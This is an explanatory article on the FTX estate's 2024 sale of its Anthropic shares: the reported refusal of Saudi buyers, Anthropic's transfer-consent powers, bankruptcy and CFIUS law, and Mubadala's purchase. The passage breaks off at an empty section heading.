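# Anthropic's reported refusal of Saudi buyers for the FTX estate's shares

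## The FTX estate's Anthropic shares and how they were sold

In March 2024 CNBC reported that Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, had ruled out Saudi investors as buyers of a large block of its shares, with executives citing national security. The shares belonged to the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which held roughly 8% of Anthropic. The report drew attention because the largest buyer was an arm of another Gulf government, Abu Dhabi's.

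Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, both invest through sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Saudi Arabia's is the Public Investment Fund (PIF). Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi, bought its Anthropic shares through ATIC Third International Investment Company. Several of the smaller buyers were special purpose vehicles (SPVs), companies that pool several investors' money for a single holding.

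### How FTX came to own the shares

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019. In October 2021 Alameda's venture arm, Alameda Research Ventures, committed $500 million to Anthropic, which then had about 40 employees and had not yet released Claude. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract under which the first of the shares were later sold, lists the original investment contract of 5 October 2021 and two amendments from March and April 2022. The investment contract was a variant of the "simple agreement for future equity", under which an investor pays at once and receives shares at a later funding round.

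The money bought 44,539,240 shares of Series B preferred stock, about 13.56% of the company, according to *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The price was a little over $11 a share. The number of shares stayed the same, but the percentage fell as Anthropic issued new shares to other investors. By 2024 it was 7.84%, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). The valuation in that headline doesn't account for the shares Anthropic has issued since.

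FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the exchange could not pay them. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, puts the shortfall in customer accounts at $8 billion. FTX and its affiliates, including Alameda Research Ventures, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 11 and 14 November. Alameda Research Ventures' Anthropic shares therefore became part of the FTX estate, the assets managed under court supervision for customers and other creditors. Bankman-Fried lost control of the companies and is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. The new management under John J. Ray III renamed Alameda Research Ventures to Clifton Bay Investments, which sold the shares.

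### Why the estate wanted cash

A bankruptcy estate exists to pay the failed company's creditors, and American bankruptcy law generally fixes their claims in dollars as of the filing date. Shares in a private company are a poor means of paying those claims because they have no exchange price and the company's own rules limit who may hold them. Their value can also drop before anybody gets paid, so managers who hold them in the hope of a rise risk the creditors' money.

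The estate's lawyer, Andrew Dietderich, told the judge that "we are selling everything and putting the money in the bank", according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*. The estate no longer had much of an alternative. Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* reports that in early 2024 the estate gave up its plan to restart the exchange, having approached roughly 75 bidders the year before. The bankruptcy was also expensive to run, with professional fees of more than $700 million by the middle of 2024, according to Bitcoinist.

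The estate treated its Anthropic shares like its other assets. It also sold between 25 and 30 million Solana tokens at around $64 each, and the token reached $293.31 in January 2025. It had already sold a stake in the software company Anysphere for its original cost of $200,000. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) lists these sales alongside the Anthropic one. With hindsight, all of them look far too early. But the managers' job was to raise money for creditors, and by early 2024 they expected to repay customers in full, partly thanks to the Anthropic shares.

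### The halted attempt and the motion of February 2024

The estate first tried to sell its shares in spring 2023, when the investment bank Perella Weinberg, running the sale, looked for buyers. The estate halted the process in June, Bloomberg reported at the time. Anthropic's value then rose. In September 2023 Amazon announced plans to invest up to $4 billion, and in December Anthropic was seeking another $750 million at a valuation of about $18 billion. At that valuation the estate's holding was worth around $1.4 billion, so the halt, whatever the reason for it, probably benefited creditors.

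In early February 2024 the estate returned to the bankruptcy court with a motion to approve one set of procedures for all its Anthropic share sales. Requesting permission for each sale would have meant a separate notice period each time, during which other parties could object. The estate's lawyers argued that the market for young AI companies was volatile and that a good price might not last long enough for separate motions. They also asked the court to handle the request faster than usual.

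In its motion, the estate sought the freedom to sell all or part of its Anthropic shares, at different times and by different means. Blockworks quotes its intention to choose "optimal and appropriate" moments after Anthropic's own "capital raising efforts". The estate probably wanted to wait because it owned nearly 8% of Anthropic and would have competed with the company for investors if it sold during a funding round. Afterwards, it could also point to the price the round had just set. The estate told the court that it planned to work with Anthropic on the sale, so it was counting on the company's cooperation from the start.

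### The customers' objection

Judge John Dorsey heard the motion on 22 February 2024. David Adler, a lawyer for a group of FTX creditors, opposed it because his clients were concerned about who would have a right to the money. Basis Desk describes the $500 million as customer deposits that Alameda had diverted. If so, customers can argue that the shares and the profit on them should go to them ahead of the estate's other creditors. BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* (2024) reported that creditors were still pressing this point in June.

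Dietderich answered that the proceeds would go into the same mixed accounts as those from everything else, and that Adler's clients had no different claim on Anthropic than on any other asset. The two sides settled the matter by adding wording to the order about creditors' rights, which let the sale go ahead without a ruling on who was entitled to the proceeds. The judge called the amended order "appropriate".

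Dorsey gave that approval at the hearing, but the purchase agreement dates the formal order to 29 February, so accounts of the case give both dates. The order allowed sales under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a bankrupt company sell property free of its creditors' claims. Buyers of the Anthropic shares therefore did not have to worry about later claims from FTX customers. Anthropic's own transfer restrictions stayed in force.

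### Two blocks at the same price

On 22 March 2024 the estate signed the purchase agreement for the first block and filed it in court. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* gives 1 April as the deadline for objections. Until the court approved the sale, the estate could still look for better offers. If a new bidder offered more per share, the estate could reduce the existing buyers' allocations to make room, after giving them notice and a chance to raise their price. Either side could withdraw from any individual purchase that had not closed by 20 July.

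The schedule attached to the agreement has 24 entries, all at $30.0045 a share, totaling 29,465,891 shares and $884 million. The estate sold the rest about ten weeks later in a second block, which it disclosed in a court filing on 31 May. BeInCrypto reports proceeds of $452.2 million, and Bitcoinist reports about 15 million shares at $30 each. Subtracting the first block from the original holding leaves 15,073,349 shares, which is consistent with both reports.

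| | First block | Second block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2024 | 31 May 2024 | |
| Shares | 29,465,891 | about 15.07 million | 44,539,240 |
| Price per share | $30.0045 | about $30 | about $30 |
| Proceeds | $884 million | $452 million | about $1.34 billion |
| Largest buyer | Mubadala, through ATIC Third | G Squared | |

The profit on the original $500 million was a little more than $800 million. Some headlines reported that figure as if it were the total proceeds.

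The price of $30 a share does not look like that of a distressed sale, so Grigera Naón's phrase "firesale prices" seems unfair to the managers. If 44.5 million shares made up 7.84% of Anthropic, $30 a share values the whole company at about $17 billion, slightly below the $18 billion of the previous December. The comparison is rough, since valuations do not all count shares in the same way. All 24 buyers paid the same price, which suggests that the estate agreed one figure for everybody instead of taking the best offer from each.

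### Who sold and who bought

The seller was Clifton Bay Investments, the agreement names Ray as its signatory, and all of the money went to the FTX estate. In the agreement, Anthropic is the "Subject Company", the company whose shares were being sold. Anthropic had a say over the transfers but received nothing from them, so it is wrong to describe the episode, as people sometimes do, as Anthropic selling a stake in itself.

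The largest buyer in the first block after Mubadala was the trading firm Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had worked before founding Alameda. It bought 3,332,833 shares for almost exactly $100 million. Funds managed by Fidelity bought $45 million worth, and the venture firm HOF Capital bought $30 million. Craig Falls, a private individual, bought about $20 million. The Ford Foundation, a charity, bought about $5 million, and another charity, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, bought about $1 million.

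Much of the rest of the schedule consists of investment vehicles. Five of the 24 entries have "Anthropic" in their names, such as Anthropic Pine Road LLC and two series of Hiive Anthropic LLC, which suggests that they were set up just for this holding. For vehicles like these, the schedule lists the vehicle and sometimes the firm behind it, but not the investors who supplied the money. That omission matters for any attempt to keep out buyers from a particular country.

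In the second block, the venture capital fund G Squared bought 4.5 million shares, a little under a third of those remaining, for about $135 million. Fund FG-BLU, one of the vehicles that bought shares in the March sale, bought more.

Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, Grigera Naón wrongly reported in *Fortune* that Jane Street had spent $1.34 billion on the shares. That is the total the estate received from all the buyers in both blocks. Jane Street bought only part of the second block, which sold for about $552 million.

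Anthropic split its stock ten for one on 17 September 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). If each preferred share converted into one ordinary share, the estate's old holding would now be about 445 million shares. At the offering price of $83.00 announced by Anthropic (2026), the holding would have been worth about $37 billion. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to Basis Desk, and at that price the holding would have been worth about $43.3 billion, about 32 times what the estate received.

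## What was reported about Saudi buyers

CNBC published its report on Friday 22 March 2024, the day the FTX estate signed the purchase agreement for the first block of shares. The estate filed its documents with the court the same day, according to the crypto news outlet Unchained. The largest part of the sale CNBC's sources were describing was therefore already signed or about to be. They expected the sale to close within a couple of weeks and said Mubadala was still looking at the shares, when Mubadala's subsidiary was committing $500 million to buy them.

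The purchase agreement can show that Mubadala bought, but the claim that Anthropic kept Saudi investors out comes from people CNBC did not name.

### What CNBC's sources told it

The Block quoted the two most important sentences. In the first, CNBC reported that Anthropic "has ruled out taking money from the Saudis" and attributed this to "people familiar with the matter", meaning at least two people. They could be almost anyone with some knowledge of the sale, such as a banker, an adviser to the estate or an Anthropic employee. A banker would know whether the company had given that instruction, but might have heard the reason only secondhand.

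In the second sentence, CNBC reported that Anthropic executives had cited national security, and attributed this to "one of the sources". CNBC therefore had at least two sources for the exclusion but only one for the reason. It did not say there which executives gave the reason or to whom.

PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* gives the fullest paraphrase of the rest of CNBC's report. Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei co-founded Anthropic and are its chief executive and president. According to CNBC's sources, they had a right to challenge potential investors but took no part in the fundraising or the discussions with investors. They had told the bankers that they would not take money from Saudi Arabia. They would not object to other sovereign wealth funds, including Mubadala.

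The founders could have stayed out of the talks and still told the bankers whom to exclude, as reported, if the Amodeis gave the bankers a rule and let them find buyers within it. That would also be the practical way to use a right to object, because a last-minute objection wastes the time of a buyer who has spent weeks studying the company.

It's less clear who made the decision. CNBC reported that the company ruled out Saudi money, executives gave the reason, and the founders instructed the bankers. These may all be the same people, since two of the founders run the company. It is unknown whether Anthropic's board discussed this.

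Anthropic probably did exclude Saudi buyers. CNBC's sources were right about Mubadala, the part of their account that can be checked against the purchase agreement. They evidently knew the sale well, which makes their claim about Saudi Arabia more believable. This is weaker evidence for the reason they gave, because someone can know exactly who the buyers were and still be guessing why others were excluded.

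### Whether there was a Saudi bid

The Block, PYMNTS and Reuters all covered CNBC's report without naming a Saudi bidder, an amount or an offer. Anthropic could have ruled out Saudi buyers without receiving a bid from one. PYMNTS mentioned interest from sovereign wealth funds in general, but the only fund it named as looking at the shares was Mubadala.

The sources' account fits several sequences of events. A Saudi fund might have approached the bankers and been turned away on Anthropic's instructions. The bankers might have drawn up a list of rich investors and asked Anthropic whether it objected to any. Or Anthropic itself might have brought up Saudi Arabia before anyone there had shown interest.

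PYMNTS noted that the PIF had grown to more than $900 billion and that Saudi Arabia was planning to invest $40 billion in AI. That makes the PIF a plausible buyer, and one that any banker selling a billion dollars of AI shares would have considered, but it is not evidence that the fund made an offer.

What the exclusion cost FTX's creditors depends on how far any Saudi interest went. If a Saudi fund had offered more than $30.0045 a share, the creditors would have lost money because of Anthropic's preferences. If no Saudi investor was interested, they lost nothing. If one was interested but hadn't made such an offer, the absence of a large potential bidder might have weakened the competition a little. Without a known bid, nobody can say how much the creditors lost, or whether they lost anything.

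Anthropic gave up no cash, since none of the proceeds were going to it. It might have lost some goodwill in Riyadh, and perhaps a useful relationship for later funding rounds. Still, it gave up much less than it would have by turning down a Saudi investment in Anthropic itself.

The scope of the exclusion is also unclear. "The Saudis" could mean only the PIF and other arms of the state, or also private Saudi investors. The exclusion may or may not have covered Saudi money in funds managed by others. Such indirect investment was a realistic possibility, since PYMNTS reported that the PIF was in talks with leading venture capital firms about investing in AI together.

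No Saudi name appears on the list of buyers, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic excluded Saudi investors. There would also be no Saudi name if none had wanted to buy, and the SPVs on the list could have had Saudi investors of their own.

### The national security reason

The only reason CNBC's source attributed to Anthropic's executives was "national security." They may have worried that a foreign government that owned shares could try to learn about the company's technology or influence its decisions. They may also have expected trouble from CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments, or feared that Saudi ownership would make it harder to work with the US government. The source did not specify the concern.

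Press coverage soon added other explanations. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* said the decision "reportedly stems from" national security and geopolitical complexities, including Saudi Arabia's relations with China and its human rights record. CryptoSlate mentioned the 2018 killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi and added that Anthropic might be wary because AI has both military and civilian uses.

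The reason that CNBC's source attributed to the executives did not include China, the military uses of AI, or human rights. China and military uses seem to have been CNBC's own suggestions, though they are reasonable guesses at what the executives meant. CNBC included human rights as background to its story.

Human rights concerns fit the stated reason, national security, least well. A national security objection is about what a shareholder might do with its position. A company could object on human rights grounds to being associated with a shareholder's money even if the shareholder got no information or influence. Anthropic's executives may have held both objections, but CNBC's source reported only the one about national security.

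The executives may also have had reasons they didn't give, though there is no particular sign that they were hiding anything. National security is a convenient reason to give a banker because it sounds serious and leaves little room for negotiation. This reason reached the public through one anonymous person, so it deserves less weight than if the company had explained it itself.

### How the claim changed in retelling

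Many outlets rewrote CNBC's story, and several confused the parties' roles, most often by describing Anthropic as the seller. The Block reported that Anthropic was "looking for a buyer" for FTX's stake and considering which sovereign wealth funds to sell it to. The Decoder, an AI news site, used the headline *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, although its article correctly explained that the shares belonged to FTX.

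CNBC's wording probably encouraged the mistaken assumption that the buyers' money would go to Anthropic. It called the buyers "potential new Anthropic backers" and wrote of Anthropic "taking money" from the Saudis. A reader who knew nothing about the bankruptcy would naturally take both phrases to mean that Anthropic was raising funds.

The Block made the opposite mistake in its later story, *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*, where it cited the same CNBC report but said FTX had ruled out Saudi investors. The difference matters because the estate's managers were raising money for creditors and had no obvious reason of their own to turn away a rich buyer, while Anthropic had no duty to those creditors and could put its own interests first.

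Later reports also described the founders as having more power. PYMNTS had described a right to challenge potential investors, which leaves open who decides if the founders object. CryptoSlate wrote of a right to "vet" them. The Decoder called it a right to "reject" them, which would give the founders the final decision. CryptoSlate's headline went further and described the founders as blocking Saudi Arabia, as if they had already used their power against an actual buyer. The extent of the right depends on Anthropic's contracts and can't be established from these paraphrases.

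CryptoSlate also wrote that Saudi Arabia "has been barred from investing in Anthropic". CNBC had reported on one sale of existing shares, and its sources did not describe a permanent ban. "Barred" on national security grounds can also sound like a government order, but CNBC reported a decision by Anthropic, a private company.

The most misleading headline was FinanceFeeds' *Saudi and UAE investors blocked from FTX's Anthropic stake sale*. It implies that Anthropic treated the two Gulf states alike, but CNBC reported that it treated them differently. The FinanceFeeds article itself names Abu Dhabi's Mubadala as a potential backer, and it wrongly places the bankruptcy court in New York instead of Delaware. CoinGape similarly contradicts itself in a single sentence, which says that "all sovereign wealth funds are still out" and that Mubadala remains a potential investor.

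*Saudi Investors Barred from FTX’s Anthropic Stake Sale Over National Security Concerns*, by Haqshanas, says that Anthropic's executives "have cited these concerns". It credits CNBC but doesn't mention that CNBC's source was one unnamed person.

### Who has confirmed it

Reuters repeated the report without confirming it. Its story, which Dunya News ran as *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*, attributes the Saudi exclusion to CNBC and takes only the size of FTX's stake from court documents. FTX and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, but that means little because companies often ignore questions about a share sale that hasn't closed.

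Reuters added that Anthropic had "privately" ruled out Saudi Arabia, which corrects the retellings that read as though the company had announced a policy. The March 2024 coverage of the Saudi exclusion all comes from one original report, though it can look like a dozen independent ones.

Journalists repeated the claim in July 2025, after the leak of a message in which Dario Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf. They used the 2024 episode as a contrast and described it with more confidence than CNBC had. Benzinga stated as fact that Anthropic "had rejected Saudi funding". Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* reported that Amodei himself had cited national security "for denying Saudi Arabian funds".

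Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, credited CNBC but wrote that Anthropic had "declined investments from Saudi Arabia", which implies that somebody had offered them. Kurko also wrote that Anthropic accepted a buyout of "its 8% stake in bankrupt crypto firm FTX", when it was FTX that held the stake in Anthropic. Kurko placed the Emirati purchase after the Saudi refusal became known, suggesting that Anthropic had softened, but Mubadala's subsidiary signed on the day CNBC published its report.

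Two months later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored". Mubadala's purchase from the FTX estate doesn't contradict this, because Bloomberg was writing about a round in which Anthropic raised new money for itself. But ignoring a region's money is milder than telling bankers to refuse one country's, so the two descriptions give different impressions of the company's attitude in 2024.

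Anthropic's own comments have been about other matters. In July 2025 a spokesperson sent Benzinga a statement about "sharing the benefits of AI" and serving the Middle East commercially. The statement neither confirms nor denies the reported refusal of Saudi buyers, because selling Claude to customers in a country is different from accepting its government as a shareholder.

Amodei's leaked message is more informative about Gulf shareholders. In the passages that Kurko quotes, Amodei wanted any investment to be "purely financial", to keep the investors from gaining "leverage" over the company. The message is good evidence of what worried him in 2025. That worry would also fit a national security objection in 2024, but the message is only weak evidence about the earlier decision, because Amodei was writing 16 months later, about the Gulf as a whole and about much larger sums that would go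 to Anthropic itself.

Gulf shareholders came up again in June 2026, when The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) criticized Anthropic for taking money from Abu Dhabi. Anthropic could have cited the Saudi exclusion as proof that it turned some governments away, but it declined to comment.

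## What power Anthropic had over who could buy

Anthropic could affect who bought the FTX estate's shares even though it was not the seller. Private companies usually limit how shareholders can sell, and Anthropic's rules applied to the estate's shares. CNBC's sources said the founders had a right to challenge investors. The purchase agreement shows more clearly what the company itself could do.

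### How private companies choose their shareholders

A transfer restriction is a term in a company's charter, bylaws or shareholder contracts that limits who a shareholder may sell to, or how. Some restrictions require the company's consent, which it can refuse at no cost. Without that consent, the sale cannot properly go ahead.

A right of first refusal is weaker. The shareholder finds a buyer, agrees on a price and reports the offer to the company. The company, or sometimes its other investors, can then buy the shares on the same terms. They usually have 30 to 60 days to decide, according to OnlyCFO, a newsletter about company finance. If nobody uses the right, the outside buyer gets the shares.

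A right of first refusal therefore lets its holder buy the shares in place of the buyer, but not veto the sale. If a Saudi fund had agreed to buy as many shares as Mubadala did, Anthropic would have needed $500 million, or other investors willing to pay it, to keep the fund out this way. The estate would have received the same price whoever bought the shares.

According to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales*, most startups require board approval for sales of common stock, the kind that employees usually hold. Practice varies more for preferred stock, the kind that investors usually hold. FTX had preferred stock, so common practice alone doesn't show that the estate needed Anthropic's consent.

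### What the purchase agreement required

Schedule B of the agreement that Clifton Bay Investments signed lists the documents governing the shares. They are FTX's original investment contracts, Anthropic's charter and bylaws, an investors' rights agreement, a voting agreement and a "Right of First Refusal and Co-Sale Agreement". When a shareholder sells, a co-sale right lets other shareholders sell some of their own shares to the same buyer.

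Anthropic restated the charter on 29 January 2024 and the three shareholder agreements the next day, days before the estate asked the court for permission to sell. The timing may be a coincidence, since companies normally redo these documents when they raise money and Anthropic had been seeking $750 million in December.

The right of first refusal may not have applied to FTX's shares. The NVCA, the trade association of American venture capital firms, publishes model contracts for startups. Its *Right of First Refusal and Co-Sale Agreement* (2026) is a contract between the company, its investors and its "Key Holders", who are the founders and usually other large holders of common stock. It mainly restricts sales by the key holders, to the investors' benefit. If Anthropic's agreement followed this pattern, FTX was among the investors who benefited. OnlyCFO writes that buyers in the FTX sale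 got waivers of the right, which would imply that it did apply, but cites no document.

Anthropic's transfer restrictions survived the "free and clear" sale because the agreement made an exception for any "Permitted Encumbrance". The exception covers restrictions under securities law and any transfer restrictions in the Schedule B documents. Each buyer also agreed to take on the seller's obligations under those documents and to sign further papers if Anthropic asked.

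These terms governed what the buyers could do with the shares later. The important term for the sale itself is "Subject Company Consent", defined as Anthropic's consent to the transfer and any other action that the Schedule B documents required of it. This consent is one of the "Transfer Documents", along with an agreement between the estate, the buyer and Anthropic. Under section 1.5, the estate and the buyer had to exchange signed Transfer Documents at closing.

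Article 5, which lists the conditions for closing, doesn't include Anthropic's consent. The main conditions are a notice filed in court, the court's order approving the sale, and each side's compliance with its promises. A buyer could not have used Article 5 to back out just because Anthropic had not signed. But without Anthropic's signature the transfer documents would have been incomplete, and a buyer who paid anyway risked owning shares that the company refused to register. The lawyers may have left consent out of Article 5 because Anthropic had already approved the buyers on the list.

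The definition doesn't prove that Anthropic had a veto. The words "as required" could mean that its consent was needed only if one of the Schedule B documents required it, and the estate did not attach those documents. Still, the parties expected Anthropic to sign something for every buyer. Experienced lawyers seem unlikely to have arranged this if the company's approval had been a formality.

Anthropic's 2026 filing to go public does not show what power it had over who could buy the FTX estate's shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists charter and bylaw documents, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement among the filing's 33 exhibits, but no right of first refusal agreement. Such agreements normally end when a company goes public, so its absence is unsurprising. Anthropic had also raised money several times since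 January 2024, so the terms of its shareholder agreements may have changed.

### Where Anthropic could have stopped a Saudi bidder

A Saudi fund interested in the shares would first have had to sign a confidentiality agreement with the FTX companies and complete a bidder questionnaire. These were the estate's requirements, so Anthropic had no formal role at this stage. It could still have told the estate's bankers not to pursue the fund, as CNBC's sources described. It could also have refused to give the fund any information about Anthropic's business, since the purchase agreement did not oblige it to help buyers with their research.

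Suppose the fund had continued and offered $33 a share for 10 million shares after the estate signed with the other buyers. At that price, the estate could have used section 4.2(b) to cut every existing buyer's allocation by about a third to make room. It could also have offered the fund some of the 15 million shares it was holding back.

The fund would then have signed a joinder, a short document making it a party to the purchase agreement. The deadline for objections was only ten days after the signing, so a fund that had not done its research beforehand would have struggled to buy into the first block, though it could have tried again for the second.

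At closing, the fund would have needed the same transfer documents as the other buyers, including Anthropic's consent. This consent requirement put Anthropic in its strongest position. It could have refused to sign, or objected in court before the judge approved the sale. Anthropic was not a party to the purchase agreement and had no rights under it, so it would have had to rely on its own charter, bylaws and shareholder contracts.

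The estate could have negotiated with Anthropic, perhaps by offering a promise that the fund would receive no confidential information, asked the judge to approve the sale over Anthropic's objection, or sold to someone else. Selling to someone else was by far the easiest option, since two dozen approved buyers were available. The agreement also let the estate abandon the whole deal if going ahead conflicted with its duties to creditors. That would have released it from its promises to the other buyers, but it would not have removed Anthropic's objection.

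An early instruction to the bankers could keep a buyer out without anyone testing whether Anthropic had the legal power to exclude them.

### Whether the estate could have overridden a refusal

Anthropic is a Delaware company, and section 202 of Delaware's corporation law allows a company to restrict transfers of its shares. The company may require shareholders to offer it their shares first, or to get its approval of a buyer. It may also forbid sales to particular people or groups, as long as its choice is not "manifestly unreasonable". A ban on funds owned by one foreign government, justified on national security grounds, would probably pass that test. Valid restrictions can bind a trustee who takes over a shareholder's property.

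Under Section 202, a company cannot impose a new restriction on shares it has already issued unless the holder agrees to it or votes for it, a rule Axios also mentions. The bylaws in Schedule B took effect on 30 March 2023, more than four months after FTX filed for bankruptcy. If Anthropic first added a consent requirement then, and the estate never accepted it, the estate could have argued that its shares were exempt. But the 2023 bylaws replaced an earlier version, which may have contained the same requirement.

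Federal bankruptcy law would have given the estate other arguments. Section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code moves almost everything a bankrupt company owns into its estate, even if a contract forbids the transfer, so Anthropic could not have used its rules to keep FTX's shares out of the estate. But when an estate sells property to an outsider, courts generally hold that it has the same rights the bankrupt company had, with the same limits.

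The estate sold the shares under Section 363, which allows a sale to remove another party's "interest" in the property only in certain situations, such as when that party consents, the interest is genuinely disputed, or the law may allow a court to make the party accept money instead. The section also overrides some contract terms triggered by bankruptcy. An ordinary consent requirement isn't one of those terms, because it applies whether or not the shareholder is bankrupt.

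Lawyers disagree about whether a company's right to approve its shareholders is an "interest" that section 363 can remove. The estate could have argued that it is, and that a veto over the highest bidder defeats the purpose of a bankruptcy sale. Some courts have refused to enforce rights of first refusal that would discourage bidders, though others have enforced them. Lawyers also disagree about whether shareholder agreements fall under section 365, which lets an estate transfer some contracts despite clauses forbidding it.

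Anthropic could have replied that FTX never owned freely saleable shares, so its creditors couldn't gain such shares through bankruptcy. The estate's managers had a duty to get the best price for what it owned, which was restricted shares. This seems the better argument where a valid consent requirement exists. Money also doesn't adequately compensate a company for losing the right to choose its shareholders, especially if its concern is national security.

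The estate never had to test any of this in court, because the purchase agreement preserved Anthropic's transfer restrictions. A lawsuit might have taken months, and the price of AI shares could have fallen in that time. Even with a good case, the estate would have had to weigh that risk against a few extra dollars a share.

### What the exclusion could have cost creditors

The estate found buyers for every share at about $30, so only a higher offer would have made much difference. If a fund had paid $33 for 10 million shares, the estate would have gained about $30 million. If the existing buyers had matched $33 to protect their allocations, the gain on the first block would have been about $88 million. A serious rival bidder could therefore have helped creditors more by raising the price other buyers paid than by buying shares itself.

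The uniform price doesn't show whether any such bidder existed. It may have been the most investors would pay, or a price the estate set before inviting approved buyers to take shares. A large Saudi purchase at $30 might also have let the estate sell everything in March. At 5% interest, getting $452 million ten weeks earlier would have been worth roughly $4 million, a small amount in a sale of this size.

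### Whether the shares carried votes

CNBC described the shares as "class B" and said they had no voting rights. Their correct name, used in the purchase agreement, is "Series B Preferred Stock". A series of preferred stock usually takes its letter from the funding round in which the company sold it. "Class B" usually means a class of common stock with different voting rights from class A. CNBC or its source probably confused the two terms.

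Anthropic's later share classes don't explain the label either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes common stock of classes A, N, T, F and E, but no class B. The shares without ordinary voting rights are class N, and Anthropic's strategic business partners hold most of them.

CNBC may still have been right that FTX's shares carried no votes, because companies can issue nonvoting preferred stock. According to AI Lab Watch's outline of the charter, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, two of the five board seats were for a group of preferred shareholders labeled "Electing". That suggests that some preferred shareholders had no say over those seats. But Schedule B includes a voting agreement, which would have been of little use for shares that never voted, though Anthropic may simply have had all its investors sign the same contracts.

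If the shares had no votes, a Saudi fund could not have used them to influence Anthropic's decisions directly. A national security objection would have had to rest on other concerns, such as access to information or the informal influence of a rich shareholder who might invest again.

### The US government's separate power

CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments, can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block it. Its power doesn't depend on Anthropic's contracts, and a sale by a bankrupt company isn't exempt.

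Under the rules in force in 2024, the committee could review any investment that might give a foreigner control of an American business. It could also review smaller investments in businesses that handled critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, but only if the investor gained a seat or observer's place on the board, access to nonpublic technical information, or a role in important decisions beyond voting its shares.

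A purely passive stake bought in the FTX sale would probably have fallen outside those rules. The estate's whole holding was 7.84% of Anthropic, and the rules did not treat a passive stake of 10% or less of the votes as control. Ordinary financial reports did not count as technical information. Some government-owned buyers had to file, but the main rule for them applied only when they acquired at least 25% of the votes.

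The rules treated Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates alike. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had exemptions, but investors from the two Gulf states did not. The committee could still have reached different conclusions about a Saudi buyer and an Emirati one, because it considers each buyer and its government's relations with other countries. A company expecting a review might therefore prefer one Gulf investor to another.

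In the purchase agreement, every buyer, including the Mubadala subsidiary, stated that its purchase needed no legal filing or approval except the court's order. The committee may still have examined the sale, since its reviews are confidential and it can look into deals that nobody has reported. But no rule required Anthropic to exclude Saudi investors from a small passive stake, so the reported exclusion was probably the company's own choice.

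### SPVs in the sale and Anthropic's later ban

Company consent is a less effective barrier when the buyer is an SPV, because Anthropic can approve the vehicle without knowing who has invested in it. Each buyer stated in the purchase agreement that it was buying for its own account and not to resell the shares in breach of securities law, but that statement did not require an SPV to name its investors. The estate's questionnaire or Anthropic's own checks may have covered those investors.

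Anthropic's public position has since become much stricter. In a notice first published in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that its bylaws restricted both common and preferred stock, that any transfer without board approval was void, and that it did not permit SPVs to acquire its stock. The notice also covered sales of "any interest" in the shares, which would include selling part of an SPV to another investor.

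According to Quartz (2026), the May version of the notice named eight firms as unauthorized, including Forge and Hiive. Vehicles run by those two firms account for four of the 24 entries in the 2024 purchase agreement and bought about 1.5 million shares for $45 million. Forge and Hiive told Axios that they handled only transfers approved by the company whose shares were being sold. A later version of the notice names neither firm.

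The ban does not make the 2024 purchases invalid. OnlyCFO argues that the SPVs in the FTX sale should be legitimate because they "apparently" had board approval. This is a reasonable inference, since the agreement called for Anthropic's consent to every buyer, but it doesn't prove that the board voted. If Anthropic approved the SPVs, it accepted in 2024 a type of shareholder that it later refused. It may have become stricter as demand for its shares grew, or it may have made an exception to help the bankrupt FTX sell quickly.

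Anthropic has had less control over who buys its stock since it went public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the trades after the offering were between investors. A Saudi fund can now buy the listed shares on Nasdaq without asking Anthropic, although CFIUS can still review foreign investments.

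## How Abu Dhabi's purchase compares

Mubadala's subsidiary ATIC Third agreed to buy 16,664,167 shares at $30.0045 each. The total is $1.25 less than $500 million, so Mubadala evidently chose a round sum and divided it by the price. It bought 57% of the first block and 37% of all the Anthropic shares FTX had held. FTX's stake was 7.84% of Anthropic in January 2024, which makes Mubadala's part roughly 2.9% of the company.

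The size of the purchase also gave Mubadala's subsidiary some power over the deal, though not over Anthropic. Under section 7.1 of the contract that Clifton Bay Investments signed, buyers taking at least half of the shares could consent on behalf of all the buyers. The subsidiary passed that threshold alone, so it could have agreed with the estate to cancel the whole contract, including the other 23 purchases.

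### Who owns and controls the buyer

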